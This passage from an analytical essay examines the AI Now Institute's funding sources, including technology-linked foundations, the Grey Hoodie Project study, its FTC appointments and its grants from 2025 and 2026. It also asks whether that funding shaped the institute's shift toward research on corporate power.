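The EGAI Fund strengthens the criticism. Ochigame treats the fund as part of the same corporate effort because most of its money came from two technology investors, Pierre Omidyar and Reid Hoffman, and its first director had led Google's public policy work on AI. By this reasoning, the $662,000 AI Now received from the fund was also technology industry money, although it came through a charity. Ochigame disclosed that Omidyar also funds The Intercept.

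In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared technology companies with tobacco companies, which paid for academic research to improve their image and draw attention away from the dangers of smoking. They looked up the funding of computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received grants or awards from large technology companies. Among those who had published on AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58%) had. When they also counted past jobs and student funding, the count rose to 32 of 33.

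The study does not mention AI Now or NYU, and its sample is a poor guide to an institute that drew on law and the social sciences. The difference between 52% and 58% is too small to mean much, because it would disappear if two fewer of the 33 had taken company money. But the study's broadest measure would have included both of AI Now's founders because of their jobs, regardless of what gifts the institute accepted.

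Abdalla and Abdalla argue that researchers who need grants will tend to propose work that funders like. They do not claim that the companies intend to distort research. The tobacco industry's intentions became clear only when lawsuits forced it to release internal documents, and they had no comparable documents from technology companies. They conclude that anyone studying the social effects of a company's technology should be financially independent of that company. AI Now later adopted much the same rule, though there is no sign that their paper was the reason.

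### How well AI Now's reply holds up

The AI Now Institute says it does not let funders influence its findings or choose its areas of research, and that its publications are evidence of this. Its 2018 report is a good test of that claim because the institute's founders were still working for Microsoft and Google at the time.

In that report, the AI Now Institute listed Google's work on a Pentagon drone program among the year's scandals and noted that Microsoft employees had asked their company to end its contracts with US immigration enforcement. Company money did not keep AI Now from recommending strict regulation of facial recognition, including a right for communities to reject the technology in public and private settings. AI Now also argued that ethical principles have little measurable effect unless someone enforces them. Ochigame would argue much of this a year later.

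This is a good answer to the charge that funders dictated what AI Now wrote. It answers Abdalla and Abdalla less well because they are also concerned about studies that researchers never propose, which don't appear in a list of publications.

### The Federal Trade Commission appointments

Critics on the right have accused AI Now of helping a wealthy donor to increase regulation. In November 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, appointed Whittaker and two AI Now colleagues, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West. According to InfluenceWatch, they joined the agency's policy planning office and worked in an informal AI strategy group that later disbanded. AI Now calls the invitation to advise the FTC an honor.

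In June 2024 the Daily Wire, a conservative news site, presented the appointments as part of a larger pattern. According to InfluenceWatch's summary, the article claimed that organizations Omidyar funded had used their influence to place people in the Biden administration's regulatory agencies. Besides AI Now, it named the Open Markets Institute, the American Economic Liberties Project and Democracy Fund.

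The evidence linking the three appointments to Omidyar's money is weak, though three is a lot for one small institute and it is reasonable to ask how they came about. InfluenceWatch lists the Omidyar Network and Luminate as AI Now's funders in 2024, more than two years after the appointments. For the years before 2021, the only Omidyar money with a confirmed amount is what the Omidyar Network put into the EGAI Fund, which had many other grantees. Confirming the $1.5 million that Luminate may have given in 2017 would strengthen the case, but it would show only that Luminate had funded the institute. InfluenceWatch cites no evidence that Omidyar or his organizations arranged government jobs for its staff.

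Ochigame suspected that Omidyar's money helped the industry avoid regulation, while the Daily Wire suspected that it led to more regulation. AI Now's recommendations fit the Daily Wire's view better, since the institute was asking governments to regulate AI well before the FTC hired anyone from it.

### Leaving NYU

The AI Now Institute says it became independent in mid-2022 but gives no reason for leaving the university. It says it refuses corporate donations because it wants to hold the technology industry accountable.

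The timing suggests three possible reasons for AI Now's move out of the university, though these are guesses. MacArthur's general support had probably just ended or was about to. Three of AI Now's leading figures had recently gone to advise a regulator, which would have made gifts from Microsoft or Google awkward. AI Now was also becoming more of a policy organization, and it now describes its approach as finding opportunities to change policy and working with a coalition of allies.

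AI Now did not become a charity in its own right when it left NYU. Aspiration, a nonprofit that works on technology and advocacy, was its fiscal sponsor by June 2024 and perhaps from the start. Holdings' *Ai Now Institute Inc*, an entry in a commercial directory of nonprofits, dates the institute's tax-exempt status to June 2025. But a page on the institute's website, with news as recent as 14 October that year, still listed Aspiration as the sponsor. In November the Ford Foundation made its grant to "AI Now Institute Inc", so by then the new charity was receiving grants in its own name.

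For about three years, AI Now was independent of NYU but still depended on another organization to receive its money. This period is hard to research because grants may appear under Aspiration's name, just as the earlier ones appear under NYU's, and a sponsor's tax return does not usually show each project's finances separately. Holdings also has no tax return on file for the new charity.

### Foundation money since 2025

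Between November 2025 and May 2026, foundations committed at least $2,867,500 to AI Now.

| Funder | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | November 2025 | $367,500 | General support for research on concentrated power in the technology industry |
| MacArthur Foundation | February 2026 | $2,000,000 | Expanding work on national security and AI |
| Humanity AI | May 2026 | $500,000 | Policy research on AI's effects on labor, climate and government |

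The Ford Foundation's grant ran for one year, to October 2026, and paid almost three times as much per year as its 2019 grant. The MacArthur Foundation's award is a third larger than its 2017 award, but the foundation did not say how long the money should last.

Ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, set up a pooled fund called Humanity AI. According to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026), AI Now was one of ten organizations to receive $500,000 each. The Partnership on AI was another, so some of AI Now's funders were also supporting a body in which the industry takes part, as they had in 2017.

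AI Now's rule against corporate donors does not exclude foundations whose money came from technology. The Omidyar Network helped pay for AI Now through a pooled fund in 2017 and again in 2026. The Ford and MacArthur foundations also supported the institute in both periods. The institute is now independent of the companies it studies but still depends heavily on a few foundations, three of which are partners in the same fund.

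The recent grants also fit poorly with AI Now's statement that its funding is generally not earmarked for specific projects. The institute used the same wording in autumn 2025 and November 2026, although it received MacArthur's $2 million for national security in between. About 87% of the money in the table is for named subjects. The statement may be literally true, because these subjects are broad enough for AI Now to choose its own studies, but the institute could not easily spend MacArthur's money on an unrelated subject such as nursing.

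### From single systems to corporate power

In 2017 AI Now typically studied how a particular system affected the people it was used to evaluate. Algorithmic impact assessments came out of this approach, since an agency assesses one system at a time.

By April 2023, AI Now's main subject was technology companies. In its first big report on the state of the field after leaving NYU, it called the concentration of economic and political power in the technology industry one of the hardest problems of the time. It wanted companies to prove that their AI products were not doing harm, and governments to enforce competition law and limit data collection. It also asked for stronger measures than audits.

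Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) went further in *Artificial Power*, writing that AI "is fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". They considered it a misplaced focus to ask whether one AI system is good or bad, and thought it more important to ask whether the power of a company like OpenAI is good for society. This was a break with the impact assessment, in which a government judges a single system.

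AI Now does not appear to have published a similar overview in 2026. Its work that year, listed in the AI Now Institute's *Research Archives*, was on narrower subjects. In April it released a set of policies that states and cities could use to stop the expansion of data centers. In July it argued in a report that AI agents meant to defend computer systems can increase the risk of cyberattacks. Later that month, according to the AI Now Institute's *Analysis Archives*, it published a study with Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in conflicts, on AI in military targeting. In September it advertised for an expert on land use, a role that would have been unusual for the institute in 2017.

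AI Now kept some of its old agenda. Brennan and colleagues still wrote about surveillance at work and due process in immigration enforcement, and in 2026 the institute expanded its research on healthcare. Bias is no longer one of its research areas, though inequality is. Safety was the least developed area at the launch and has become one of the largest, but it now concerns weapons and cyberattacks more than hospital software.

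The change between 2017 and 2025 was already under way in 2018. That year's report attributed some of the lack of accountability to "a highly concentrated AI sector" and recommended studying the energy and labor that AI systems require.

### Did the grants lead or follow?

For each of the three recent grants, AI Now had published on the subject well before the funder announced or approved the money.

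| Subject | AI Now had published on it by | Recent grant for it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated corporate power | April 2023 | Ford, November 2025 | 31 months |
| Military AI and national security | June 2024 | MacArthur, February 2026 | 20 months |
| Labor and climate | August 2023 | Humanity AI, May 2026 | 33 months |

The gaps are minimums, since there may be earlier publications. Labor, for example, had been on the agenda since 2016. MacArthur described its grant as helping to "scale" AI Now's work on national security, which implies that the work already existed, and AI Now had a national security fellow by autumn 2025. These three grants therefore did not start the research they paid for.

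Foundation grants may have changed the balance of AI Now's research. The institute listed 14 people on its website in autumn 2025, including fellows and advisers, and 21 in November 2026. The additions included a fellow for data center policy and several people working on healthcare. MacArthur's money may have let AI Now do much more on national security than it would have done with general support.

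The bigger uncertainty is about the grants from 2022 to 2025, when most of the change took place. InfluenceWatch lists the Open Society Foundations, Ford, Mozilla, the Omidyar Network and Luminate as funders as of June 2024, but gives no amounts or purposes. An undated Ford Foundation feature presents Myers West as the leader of a grantee and quotes her on how few companies control the data and computing power that AI needs. It calls her managing director, a title she no longer had by June 2024, so Ford was probably promoting this argument and funding AI Now well before the grant of November 2025. If one of these funders asked for work on corporate power in 2022, the funding would have come before the change in agenda rather than after it.

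Publication dates cannot rule out influence from funders, because a foundation may discuss a grant for months before approving it, and an institute can guess what its funders will want next.

AI Now had stopped taking company money by mid-2022, and less than a year later it published a report that mainly targeted the power of large technology companies. We would expect this sequence if Abdalla and Abdalla's argument is right. But two other events could also explain the change in agenda. AI Now's leaders had just spent time at a competition regulator, and ChatGPT's release in between had made a few companies far more prominent. AI Now's 2018 report also counts against the idea that company money had kept the institute quiet, because it criticized the industry's concentration while the institute's founders worked for two of the largest firms.
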